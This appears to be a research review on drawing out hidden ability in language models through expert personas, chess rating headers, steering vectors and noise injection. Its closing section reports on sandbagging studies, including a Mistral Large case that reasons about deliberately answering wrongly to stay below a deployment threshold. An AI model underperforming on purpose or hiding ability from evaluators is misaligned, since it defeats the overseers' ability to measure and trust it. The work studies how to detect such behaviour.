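| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |

"Procedure" measures whether the model produced complete, usable work, such as a working plan or a full table. Personas improved it in every model except Claude, but all eight models followed instructions less well. The odds of following instructions fell to about an eighth of what they were without a persona, and adjusting for answer length barely changed this figure.

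The gains in depth and procedure are fairly reliable as judgements of quality. They remained after adjusting for length, which matters because automated judges tend to give long answers higher grades. Grades from judges in three other model families showed effects in the same direction, and the grades on these two measures matched those of human annotators well. For the correctness of claims about the subject, the main judge's grades improved for seven models, but the overall effect changed sign when other judges graded a sample. The study therefore does not show that personas make current models more accurate.

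In six of the eight models, personas slightly increased the number of specific, unsupported claims. This increase disappeared after the adjustment for length, so it probably arose because longer answers contain more details that can be wrong. Such details make an answer look more expert but also make it harder to trust. Ji and colleagues examined 321 of the unsupported claims from their largest Qwen model and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were names of institutions or other entities.

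In one example, a user asked for Python code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The model wrote a standard prediction program. After the researchers added the persona "as a data scientist" to the request, the answer dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and included a warning that the usual treatment with large amounts of fluid can harm patients with brain injuries. The answer's grade for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

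The model must already have had this knowledge, since three or four extra words could not supply it. In that sense, the persona brought out unused ability. But the plain prompt did not specify a specialist's answer, so the persona may only have made the request clearer. An instruction to "include the details a specialist would consider", without a persona, would test this. If it worked equally well, the gain would come from specifying the task, and explaining it would not require assuming that the model estimates its own competence.

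A persona seems to change a model's style most easily. In Ji and colleagues' study, models readily adopted a tone that suited the assigned role but less often adopted the role's particular viewpoint. However, human annotators disagreed with the judge about tone, so the researchers treat this result as descriptive.

### Personas with little knowledge

On a standard board, subtracting the skill vector weakened Karvonen's networks far more than adding it strengthened them. Personas might show a similar asymmetry. A model that answers 72 per cent of four-option questions correctly can gain at most 28 percentage points, but it can lose 47 before it falls to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

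In Zheng and colleagues' study, some personas lowered accuracy and none raised it. The ones that lowered it included experts, such as "ecologist" for Mistral. In Hu and colleagues' study, personas of experts in the relevant subject also lowered accuracy. These losses probably come from adding a persona at all, so they are weak evidence that the models were imitating people who know less.

A better test would ask a strong model to answer as a person who performs badly. According to Hu and colleagues' review, Kumar and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that models failed to simulate such personas. This may be because assistant training rewards correct answers so consistently that a description of a weak student cannot fully override it. The result does not show that low-knowledge personas leave accuracy unaffected, because a model could lose some accuracy and still score well above the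 student it is supposed to imitate.

To compare the two directions fairly, researchers would need expert and beginner personas of equal length, tested on the same questions. They would also need a neutral persona, perhaps one that mentions only where the person lives, to measure how much the extra text alone lowers performance. The beginner prompt should describe a person without telling the model to make mistakes, because that would test whether the model follows instructions.

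### Chess games with names and ratings in the header

In chess, a persona can be specified more precisely, by a rating. The usual text format for a chess game begins with a header that can list the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by the moves. A language model trained on such files is therefore trained on ratings alongside the play they describe. If the model has learned the connection, a header with two ratings of 2900 should make it predict stronger moves than a header with two ratings of 1200.

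Carlini used this approach in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text and plays chess well. The header of his prompt described a game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. He writes that the names and ratings made little difference, but he did not run a comparison.

His experiments suggest that the moves can affect the model's predictions more than the header does. He kept the header, with its two high ratings, but began the game with a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move, presumably because people who play this opening are rarely serious and their opponents often copy them.

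Carlini also gave the model puzzles in which the same position came either from the real game or from a legal but absurd sequence of moves. It solved about half as many after the absurd sequences. He suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak, or might have lost track of the board. Either could also explain the results with Karvonen's random openings. Changing the ratings in the header while keeping the absurd moves would help to separate the two explanations, since a header could correct only the model's estimate of the players' skill.

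*Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post from the same period, covers 878 games by four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1750. The main header described a world championship game with Carlsen, rated 2885, as White. An altered header with invented players rated 2737 and 2612 had no specific effect on an older model, text-davinci-003. This is a weak test of headers, because 72 of that model's 73 games contained an illegal move and both headers listed only elite ratings. Both headers also stated that White won, which could make strong moves by White more likely. A proper test would vary the ratings widely and leave out the result.

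*ChessGPT* (2023) trained a language model on chess games and writing about chess, then changed the rating in the prompt and scored the moves the model favoured. The scores varied only slightly between ratings. The researchers suggest that the model had learned an average way of playing and made little use of the rating.

More recent work shows that words and ratings can control play when training connects them to moves closely enough. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attached a language model to a frozen copy of the network behind Leela Chess Zero and trained the added parts on about 67 million moves from human games, each with a written description that could include the players' ratings. After training, the probabilities of the network's preferred moves changed fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rose.

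This success mostly concerns weaker play. The Leela network was already far stronger than most people, so the prompt probably controls how much of that strength is held back. On one set of online blitz games, the unmodified network's top choice matched the human move 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for UniMaia. For ratings far below those in the training data, the network drifted back towards stronger play. Small changes in wording could also noticeably alter its moves. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in Allie by entering ratings without words.

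Siu and Istead also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on the same blitz games, with the players' ratings and the time limit in the header. Its top choice matched the human move 55.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 per cent for Allie and 52.3 per cent for Maia-2. A general language model given a header can therefore predict human play about as well as networks built for the purpose. The main comparison has no run without the ratings, so we cannot tell from it how much they contributed.

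Putting a high rating in the prompt may add little because of which games the model was trained on. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper stating that GPT-4's pretraining data included only chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. A model trained on such games has seen few examples of weak play, so it already predicts fairly strong moves by default. If OpenAI filtered the games for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same way, that could explain Carlini's impression that the header mattered little.

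Prompts that make the task clearer have had more visible effects. Willison describes experiments in which three examples of valid moves greatly improved a model's play. Asking the model to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped, perhaps because this made the current position easier to work out. However, a prompt could improve a model's results just by preventing illegal moves, without improving the quality of its legal ones. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues) measures the legality of moves separately from their quality in games by more than 50 models.

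Even training on a famous player's games does not necessarily transfer the player's strength. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer rated about 1890, which the researchers trained further on the moves of 14 players, ten current stars and four historical. Thirteen of the resulting models stayed within about 20 points of the original. The fourteenth, trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games, shifted most towards its player's choices, and its rating fell to 1850. A model can predict a grandmaster's moves more accurately on average without reproducing the calculations his strength depends on. Putting a player's name in a header, without further training, is unlikely to supply those calculations.

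Training models to play good moves has produced much larger gains. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model whose rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on the results of searches through possible moves. In the same test, Queen finished more than 450 points ahead of Gemini and more than 600 ahead of Sol, both general-purpose models. Each model played only 32 games, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but the gaps are too large for chance alone to explain.

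## Steering vectors meant to raise a language model's ability

A capability steering vector, unlike an expert persona, changes a model's activations directly, as Karvonen's skill vector did in chess. Some researchers build these vectors from the difference between a model's right and wrong answers, and others from the reasoning steps of a second, better model. Still others use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training adjusts the vector to make high-scoring answers more likely.

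Most of these vectors raise scores on the tasks their makers chose. Higher scores do not show that they work like the chess vector, because accuracy can rise without any change in the model's estimate of competence. For example, the model may write out a step it would otherwise have skipped, stop favouring one of two answers, or begin its reply with a better word.

### Vectors from right and wrong answers

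Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, cite Karvonen's result as a precedent and use much the same method. They recorded a model's residual stream at the last token of each training example and subtracted the activations for unsuccessful reasoning from those for successful reasoning. They then added either the average difference or the first principal component (the direction along which the differences vary most) at the model's middle layer.

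Good examples of unsuccessful reasoning were hard to find. Asking the model for a wrong answer gave poor results, perhaps because giving one on request itself takes good reasoning. The model's own mistakes were also unreliable examples. In one task, the model had to name who John gives the groceries to after he and Mary go to the store. "Carl" counts as a mistake, although nothing in the sentence rules him out. The researchers therefore also tried strings of 75 random letters as negative examples. A vector built that way separates worked problems from gibberish rather than strong solvers from weak ones.

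The gains were mostly small. Two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, improved slightly on the task with Mary and John, but the average probability of the right name hardly changed. Neither model could do the harder tasks at all, and Højer and colleagues did not expect a vector made from a model's own activations to help it with a task it cannot do. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on bAbI, a set of simple deductions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The bAbI vector raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as the GSM8K vector did, so its effect was not tied to the content of one task.

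In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model must give the total. Without the vector, Mistral answered 2.5. With it, the response was word for word the same until Mistral added that half of 2 is 1 bolt, after which it reached the correct total of 3. This suggests that the gain came from the vector making the model write down intermediate results that it could already calculate.

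The best scale for GSM8K in this example was −2.6. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, so the negative scale does not mean that the model improved by moving towards bad reasoning, but the result also cannot confirm that the direction runs from bad reasoning to good. Accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the scale changed. The researchers attribute this to fragile representations, but chance could produce the same pattern.

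Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used right and wrong answers to correct language models' tendency to accept invalid arguments whose content sounds true and reject valid ones whose content sounds absurd. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, each with two premises and a conclusion, varying validity and plausibility separately. They had the model label 2,400 training arguments "valid" or "invalid", averaged its activations separately for correct and wrong answers, and took the difference between the two averages.

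Without worked examples in the prompt, the vector raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 78.3 to 85.1 per cent in one with 8 billion. Accuracy in the other six models changed by at most a little over 2 points. The researchers chose the scale with the best ratio of accuracy to content effect, their measure of how unevenly a model performs across the types of argument, so the chosen scale could lower accuracy. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0 to 83.3 per cent.

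Much of the gain probably came from correcting a bias towards one answer. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative scale generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments. This would happen if a model said "valid" too often. Its wrong answers would mostly be "valid" and its right answers a mixture, so subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones would give a direction towards saying "invalid". Suppose such a model judges 95 per cent of valid arguments correctly but only 40 per cent of invalid ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 67.5 per cent. If steering it towards "invalid" changed these figures to 80 and 75 per cent, its accuracy would rise to 77.5 per cent, even though it was no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

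Adding the same steering vector for every argument did not help two of the models, so the researchers let its sign depend on the argument. For each argument, their program looked up the most similar activations in the training set, checked whether most of them came from valid arguments, and steered the model towards the corresponding answer. This raised accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, but left it unchanged in a Qwen model of the same size. The Llama result shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model was not using. However, the whole task was to judge validity, and the lookup did this using correctly labelled examples, so the vector mainly passed the lookup's result to the output.

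*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) derives a steering vector by contrasting prompts that call for reasoning with prompts that call for recall. The researchers added this vector, or its reverse, while two small models chose the meanings of idioms in 18 languages. Average gains ranged from 0.36 to 0.78 percentage points. Steering towards recall often helped slightly more than steering towards reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning about an idiom depends on remembering its possible meanings.

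A simpler explanation for the gains is the choice of layer. For every language, task, direction and source of the vector, the researchers tried 15 layers in the Llama model or 17 in the Qwen model and reported the best result. Many of the tests had about 200 questions. If a useless edit changed one result in 200 on average, equally often for better or worse, and its effects at different layers were independent, the best of 15 layers would show a gain of about 0.9 percentage points by chance. Picking the best layer would also explain why opposite directions both appeared to help.

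The closest equivalent to Karvonen's contrast would be between texts by experts and novices on the same subject, but none of these vectors uses it. A right answer is a less reliable sign of skill than a chess rating, because weak solvers are sometimes right and strong ones sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues' vector for a user's education comes closer to that contrast, but they did not test its effect on accuracy. The results above are therefore poor evidence for or against a general direction for expertise.

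### Switching on a reasoning model's steps

Some models receive further training to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares these "thinking models" with base models, which have learned only to continue text. A thinking model checks results, sets smaller goals and abandons approaches that fail. The researchers ask whether a base model can already do these things and lacks only the ability to choose when to do them.

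They first sorted the thinking model's sentences into types. To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The final versions had between 5 and 15 features, each representing one type of reasoning step. When they retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93 per cent of the features matched on average, so the types did not depend on a single run.

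Next, they trained a vector in the base model for each type of step. They fed the thinking model's text to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. The autoencoder identified the type of step at each of these tokens, and they adjusted that type's vector so that the base model would predict the thinking model's token. A small additional network learned how strongly to apply the vectors.

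The two models run side by side on a new problem. If they predict the same token, the program outputs it. Otherwise, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the thinking model's activations, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model a little over a third of the way through its layers. The base model then produces the token.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Gap recovered" is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models that steering the base model closed.

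| Thinking model | Base model | Base model with vectors | Thinking model alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ 32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

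Over three mathematics tests, the vectors recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on their own answers. The vectors recovered much less for the R1-Distill models, which learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. The paper's summary gives 11 per cent for these models, but the four pairs in its results average about 8 per cent. The average reaches 11 per cent if it includes QwQ, which had both kinds of training.

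Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, whereas imitation also teaches new ones. The best comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models that started from the same base model and reached similar scores. The vectors recovered 60 per cent of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but 15 per cent for the one trained by imitation. In the terms used for chess, reinforcement learning would bring out unused ability, and imitation would supply ability that was partly missing. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may also arise because their method of fitting vectors works less well for imitation-trained models.

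Part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, with 61 per cent against 64 on MATH500 and 70 against 72 on GSM8K. Larger models in the same family usually solve more problems, so something else probably lowered its scores, such as the format of its answers or a failure to stop after giving them. Vectors that fixed such a fault would close much of the gap without making the model better at mathematics.

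The thinking model also affects which vector is used, as well as when. At every token it indicates whether it agrees with the base model, and the program uses its activations to choose the vector. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to about 12 per cent of tokens or fewer for the reinforcement-trained pairs, cannot carry enough information to reveal the answers. But each choice among 15 vectors can carry up to log2(15) ≈ 3.9 bits, so 60 steered tokens in a 500-token solution could carry up to about 230 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. The vectors probably do not encode answers, since each stands for a broad type of step, but the small number of steered tokens does not prove this.

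### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did without a second model. They froze all of a model's weights, added a vector of zeros after a layer, and trained only that vector. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them. The training signal for an answer y to a problem x was

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − average r over the 16 answers

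where r is the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Training changes the vector to make answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

In earlier work, the same group found that training one such vector at every layer can match the performance of a model that has had this training on all its weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers and 3,584 dimensions, that means training about 100,000 numbers instead of 7 billion. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* examines what these vectors do by training a vector at one layer at a time and testing it on six sets of mathematics problems.

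A single vector at almost any layer improved accuracy. Several of these vectors matched the full set when the program always chose the most probable token, but none did when it sampled tokens at a temperature of 1. This suggests that part of the full set's advantage comes from raising the probability of tokens the model already rated as likely. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, and produced much of the improvement in the chess networks that surpassed their training data.

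The vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer processes it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model's scores for the next token become

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

where h is the final activation, s is the vector and W is the output matrix. The term Ws is the same at every position, so the vector gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token most closely aligned with the vector was "To".

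A fixed bonus has the most effect where a token is already plausible. A bonus of 3 raises a probability of 0.1 to about 0.69, but a probability of 0.0001 only to about 0.002. "To" is a natural way to begin a solution, as in "To find the area, we first need the radius", but is unlikely at most later points. Sinii and colleagues found that the vector's effect was concentrated on the first token of the answer.

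They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector itself had closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training, so this one word was worth at least

0.75 · 0.5 ≈ 0.38

of what full training achieved. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and favoured "Step". When the program always chose the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest that this is because the vector continues to alter the scores after the first token, when the change is no longer useful.

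The vector one layer earlier raised accuracy further. It also favoured "To", but it made words for procedures more likely too, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". Line breaks and the marks that begin a Python comment also became more likely. Sinii and colleagues think these changes may stop the model from ending too soon and encourage it to reason in code. Vectors at earlier layers changed the final activations in a different direction from the last-layer vector, so their effect is unlikely to come only from the opening word.

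The method has since spread to other models and tasks. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) describes trained vectors at layers 5 to 20 of Qwen3 models for scientific questions and instruction following as well as mathematics. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that trained vectors alone outperformed full reinforcement learning in an image generator.

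### Effects that reverse on individual questions

A rise in average accuracy can hide many answers that changed from right to wrong. If a vector raises a score from 600 to 630 out of 1,000, it may have corrected 30 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 180 and made 150 wrong. Sandmann and colleagues reported both gains and losses for their chess edit, but studies of capability vectors usually report only the net change.

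In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering vectors shift a model's answers in the wrong direction. They built vectors for 36 traits in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested each on 500 questions with two possible answers. The average effect was in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions the vector made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the trait. Rewording the prompts used to build the vectors did not solve the problem. Seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

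The best explanation they found is in the examples used to build the vector. When the differences between individual positive and negative examples point in similar directions, the vector has a stronger effect and less often has the opposite of the intended effect. It also works better when the positive and negative activations form separate groups along the vector, with little overlap. Braun's thesis suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a trait.

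Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this on six newer models and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

SNR = |μ|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here μ is the steering vector, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. The correlation between this ratio and the strength of steering was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in strength. In a simulation where the true direction was known in advance, a high ratio was a good sign that the averaging had found it.

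The results suggest why vectors built from right and wrong answers could be less reliable than vectors for a trait such as flattery, although neither study measured reasoning. A model can fail a mathematics problem because it misread the question, made a multiplication error or never learned the method. The differences between right and wrong runs would then point in several directions, and their average might match none of them well. Researchers could check this before steering, since computing the ratio requires only the activations used to build the vector.

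### Transfer to other tasks and models

Valentino and colleagues applied the vectors they had fitted on syllogisms, with the same scales, to two other reasoning tasks. ProntoQA requires deductions from a longer list of premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when formal logic and common sense lead to different conclusions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

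| Model | Syllogisms | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 49.6 → 53.6 | 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 53.6 → 56.4 | 88.2 → 88.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 62.2 → 52.2 | 92.0 → 85.6 |

The paper gives the ProntoQA changes as +8.1, +5.2 and −16.1 per cent of each model's starting score. In percentage points, Llama gained 4.0, Qwen gained 2.8 and Gemma lost 10.0. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. The margin of error on a single score would then be about 4.4 points, so the two gains could be due to chance, but the loss is probably real. ProntoQA's questions are true or false, so Llama started at the level of guessing, and both Qwen and the steered Gemma scored only slightly above it.

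Trained vectors also transfer unevenly between models. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between closely related versions of the same model. Vectors from the base 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the chat version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was only 55 per cent. Vectors from the mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter model made the chat version worse, by about a third as much as its own vectors improved it.

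### Losses in general ability

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to its target. In their experiments on syllogisms, Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering raised perplexity on English text by 2.0 per cent in Llama, 4.0 per cent in Qwen and 8.6 per cent in Gemma. Gemma also lost the most on the two new reasoning tasks, which suggests that its vector did some general damage.

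Raj's study from November 2026 measures this trade-off in the most detail, though for traits such as flattery and refusal rather than for ability. Raj tried limits of 1 and 5 points on the loss allowed on any of three standard benchmarks, in addition to the 3-point limit described earlier. For each of the 56 combinations of model, trait and direction, Raj chose the scale that changed the trait most within the limit, then tested that scale on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the trait and stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks.

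| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable scale | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

With a limit of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the trait on new questions, so the failures were almost all on the benchmarks. This was partly because Raj used a strict test, which required the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the measured change, to stay within the limit. Suppose an edit changed whether 4 per cent of the answers were right on a 1,500-question benchmark, with gains and losses equally likely. The margin of error would be about 1 point, so the edit would fail about half the time despite doing no harm on average.

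Steering also caused losses outside the three benchmarks. Besides the fall in GSM8K accuracy described earlier, perplexity rose by an average of 6.6 per cent under the settings with a 3-point limit, and rose more under stronger steering. Some effects changed when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Steering towards hallucination (stating false information as fact) and steering away from it both increased it slightly. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended by the 4,096-token limit. Raj also cites 2026 studies by Sprejer and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, which found that steering reduced accuracy and output quality.

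A capability vector might do less damage than a trait vector because it aims to improve accuracy. However, small losses elsewhere also matter more. A loss of 3 points may be acceptable if a model stops flattering its users, but it would outweigh most of the gains that Valentino and colleagues found and all of the average gains on idioms.

### Random directions, better prompts and longer reasoning

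Few of the experiments included both a random-direction control and a comparison with a prompt, which would show whether a prompt alone could produce the same gain.

| Vector | Random-direction control | Comparison with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Højer and colleagues, reasoning | Not in the main results | None in the main results |
| Valentino and colleagues, syllogisms | Not in the main results | Four worked examples |
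| Almheiri and colleagues, idioms | Not in the main results | None for the steered models |
| Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning steps | Yes | Same prompt with and without steering |
| Sinii and colleagues, trained vectors | Not in the main results | One added word |

A random control would matter most for the idioms, where it should include the same search over layers. If the best of 15 random vectors also gained about half a point, the idiom gain would need no further explanation. Random vectors are unlikely to produce a 15-point gain on the syllogisms. A vector that only favoured "valid" or "invalid" would be a more informative control there, because it would show how much of the gain comes from correcting the bias.

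Venhoff and colleagues ran several controls on two of their reinforcement-trained pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The complete method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap. Random vectors of equal length reduced accuracy below that of the unsteered base model. Choosing randomly among the learned vectors recovered 20 to 28 per cent of the gap. So about a third of the gain came from applying any learned vector where the two models disagreed, and the rest depended on choosing the right one.

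The base model had the same prompt and the same limit of 2,048 tokens with and without steering, but the vectors could still have led it to use more of those tokens. A stronger comparison would give the base model worked examples, or a prompt to check each step, and match the length of the steered and unsteered answers. The method also requires running the thinking model, which anyone using the method could ask directly, so it is more useful for studying what training changed than for getting better answers.

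Valentino and colleagues compared steering to a prompt containing four worked examples. The prompt often lowered accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 40.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The examples probably disrupted the format of the answers, so this is a weak test of prompting. The models also had to judge each argument immediately, without reasoning step by step. The researchers cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on logical deductions but did not fully remove the influence of plausibility. Their main results do not compare such reasoning with steering.

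Longer reasoning probably contributed to the gains that Højer and colleagues found on GSM8K, since their steered model solved the robe problem by writing one more step. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, other researchers have used vectors to make models reason step by step without a prompt that asks for it. A user can get the same effect with a short instruction. The survey also describes a failed attempt to steer a model so that its written reasoning matched how it reached its decisions.

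Sinii and colleagues tested a one-word prompt and found that it accounted for most of the last-layer vector's gain. For their other vectors, a random direction would be too weak a control, because reinforcement learning has already selected directions that raise the score. A second vector trained with random rewards would be a better control. If it also raised accuracy, the gain would come partly from effects of training unrelated to correct answers, such as greater confidence in the model's usual choices.

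## Activation edits on models trained or told to underperform

When a steering vector raises an ordinary model's score by 2 points, the vector may be weak, or the model may already have been near its best. Model organisms of sandbagging remove this uncertainty because researchers know both their full and suppressed accuracy.

### Three ways to make a model underperform

The simplest way to make a model underperform is to tell it to. Tan and colleagues instructed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer wrongly while appearing to try, and compared this with instructing the same models, with unchanged weights, to answer correctly.

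A password-locked model is trained to underperform when the password is missing. Its prompt then contains only the question, with no instruction to do badly, so an edit that recovers its accuracy can't work just by making the model ignore an instruction.

A third kind of underperforming model is trained with reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers to ordinary questions and for wrong answers when the prompt contained an evaluation cue. They trained it on six wordings of the cue and tested it on a seventh, which said that the next question would count towards its score. The model gave wrong answers with the new wording too, so it had learned something broader than the six phrases. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to a model that sandbags of its own accord, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and rewarded it.

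The form of the underperformance also matters. A model trained to copy a weaker model still gets some questions right, and it resembles a chess network that predicts a weak player's moves. A model trained to pick wrong answers has to avoid the right ones, and most of the successful edits described below were on models of this kind.

### Steering vectors that recovered little

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden ability from model organisms. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise its findings in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts and fine-tuning (further training on correct answers) recovered the ability, but adding a steering vector did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

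In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a sandbagging model behave as if nobody were testing it. They told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. They then steered the model with vectors from linear probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. This recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy at every steering scale they tried.

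The researchers also steered with 15 features from a sparse autoencoder. The best result recovered 25 per cent of the gap, which looks like a partial success. But the suppressed model was scoring below the guessing rate of 25 per cent, so random answers alone would have recovered

R = (25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 0.22

A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent, almost exactly this amount. The choice of feature had some effect, since features related to deception, test awareness or multiple-choice answering produced 12 of the 14 best results, but the best of them raised accuracy only to about 26 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues call the results ambiguous because the features may only have added noise.

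One of the 15 features, labeled as expressing or achieving the best performance, was close to a skill vector, but it had no significant effect. This result does not support premise 6, that a model withholds ability through the same direction that makes it imitate low skill, though the evidence is weak because it concerns one feature in one model.

The probe vectors may have failed for two reasons. First, the prompt told the model to underperform, so the model did not need to infer whether it was being tested, and changing that inference would not help. Nguyen and colleagues favour this explanation. Second, they tried only scales of 0.5 and 1 in each direction, which may have been too small. The model clearly still had the ability, because adding a short statement about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent of the gap.

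### Random noise in the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used a much less targeted method. They added random numbers to a model's weights, expecting that some of this noise would disrupt the sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability. For each model, they tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and calculated

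φ = m / b

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy with it. Sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3, while no ordinary model exceeded 1.15.

Scrambled answers can inflate both this ratio and the gap recovered on multiple-choice tests. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, provides better evidence because models have to work out a number they are unlikely to guess. Two models told to underperform had ratios of 1.80 and 1.86 on this test, and a password-locked model had a ratio of 5.0, though with a standard error of 1.7.

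The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. It was told to perform as well as possible, but one of the files it read contained a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on arithmetic. It solved only two thirds of 30 problems. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the threshold.

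With noise added, two versions of the model solved all 30 problems, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. The search over noise levels could account for part of the gain. If a model has a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, its best score in 500 independent attempts at the set would typically be about 27. But two perfect scores would be very unlikely by chance, so the noise probably had a real effect, possibly by making the model overlook the note.

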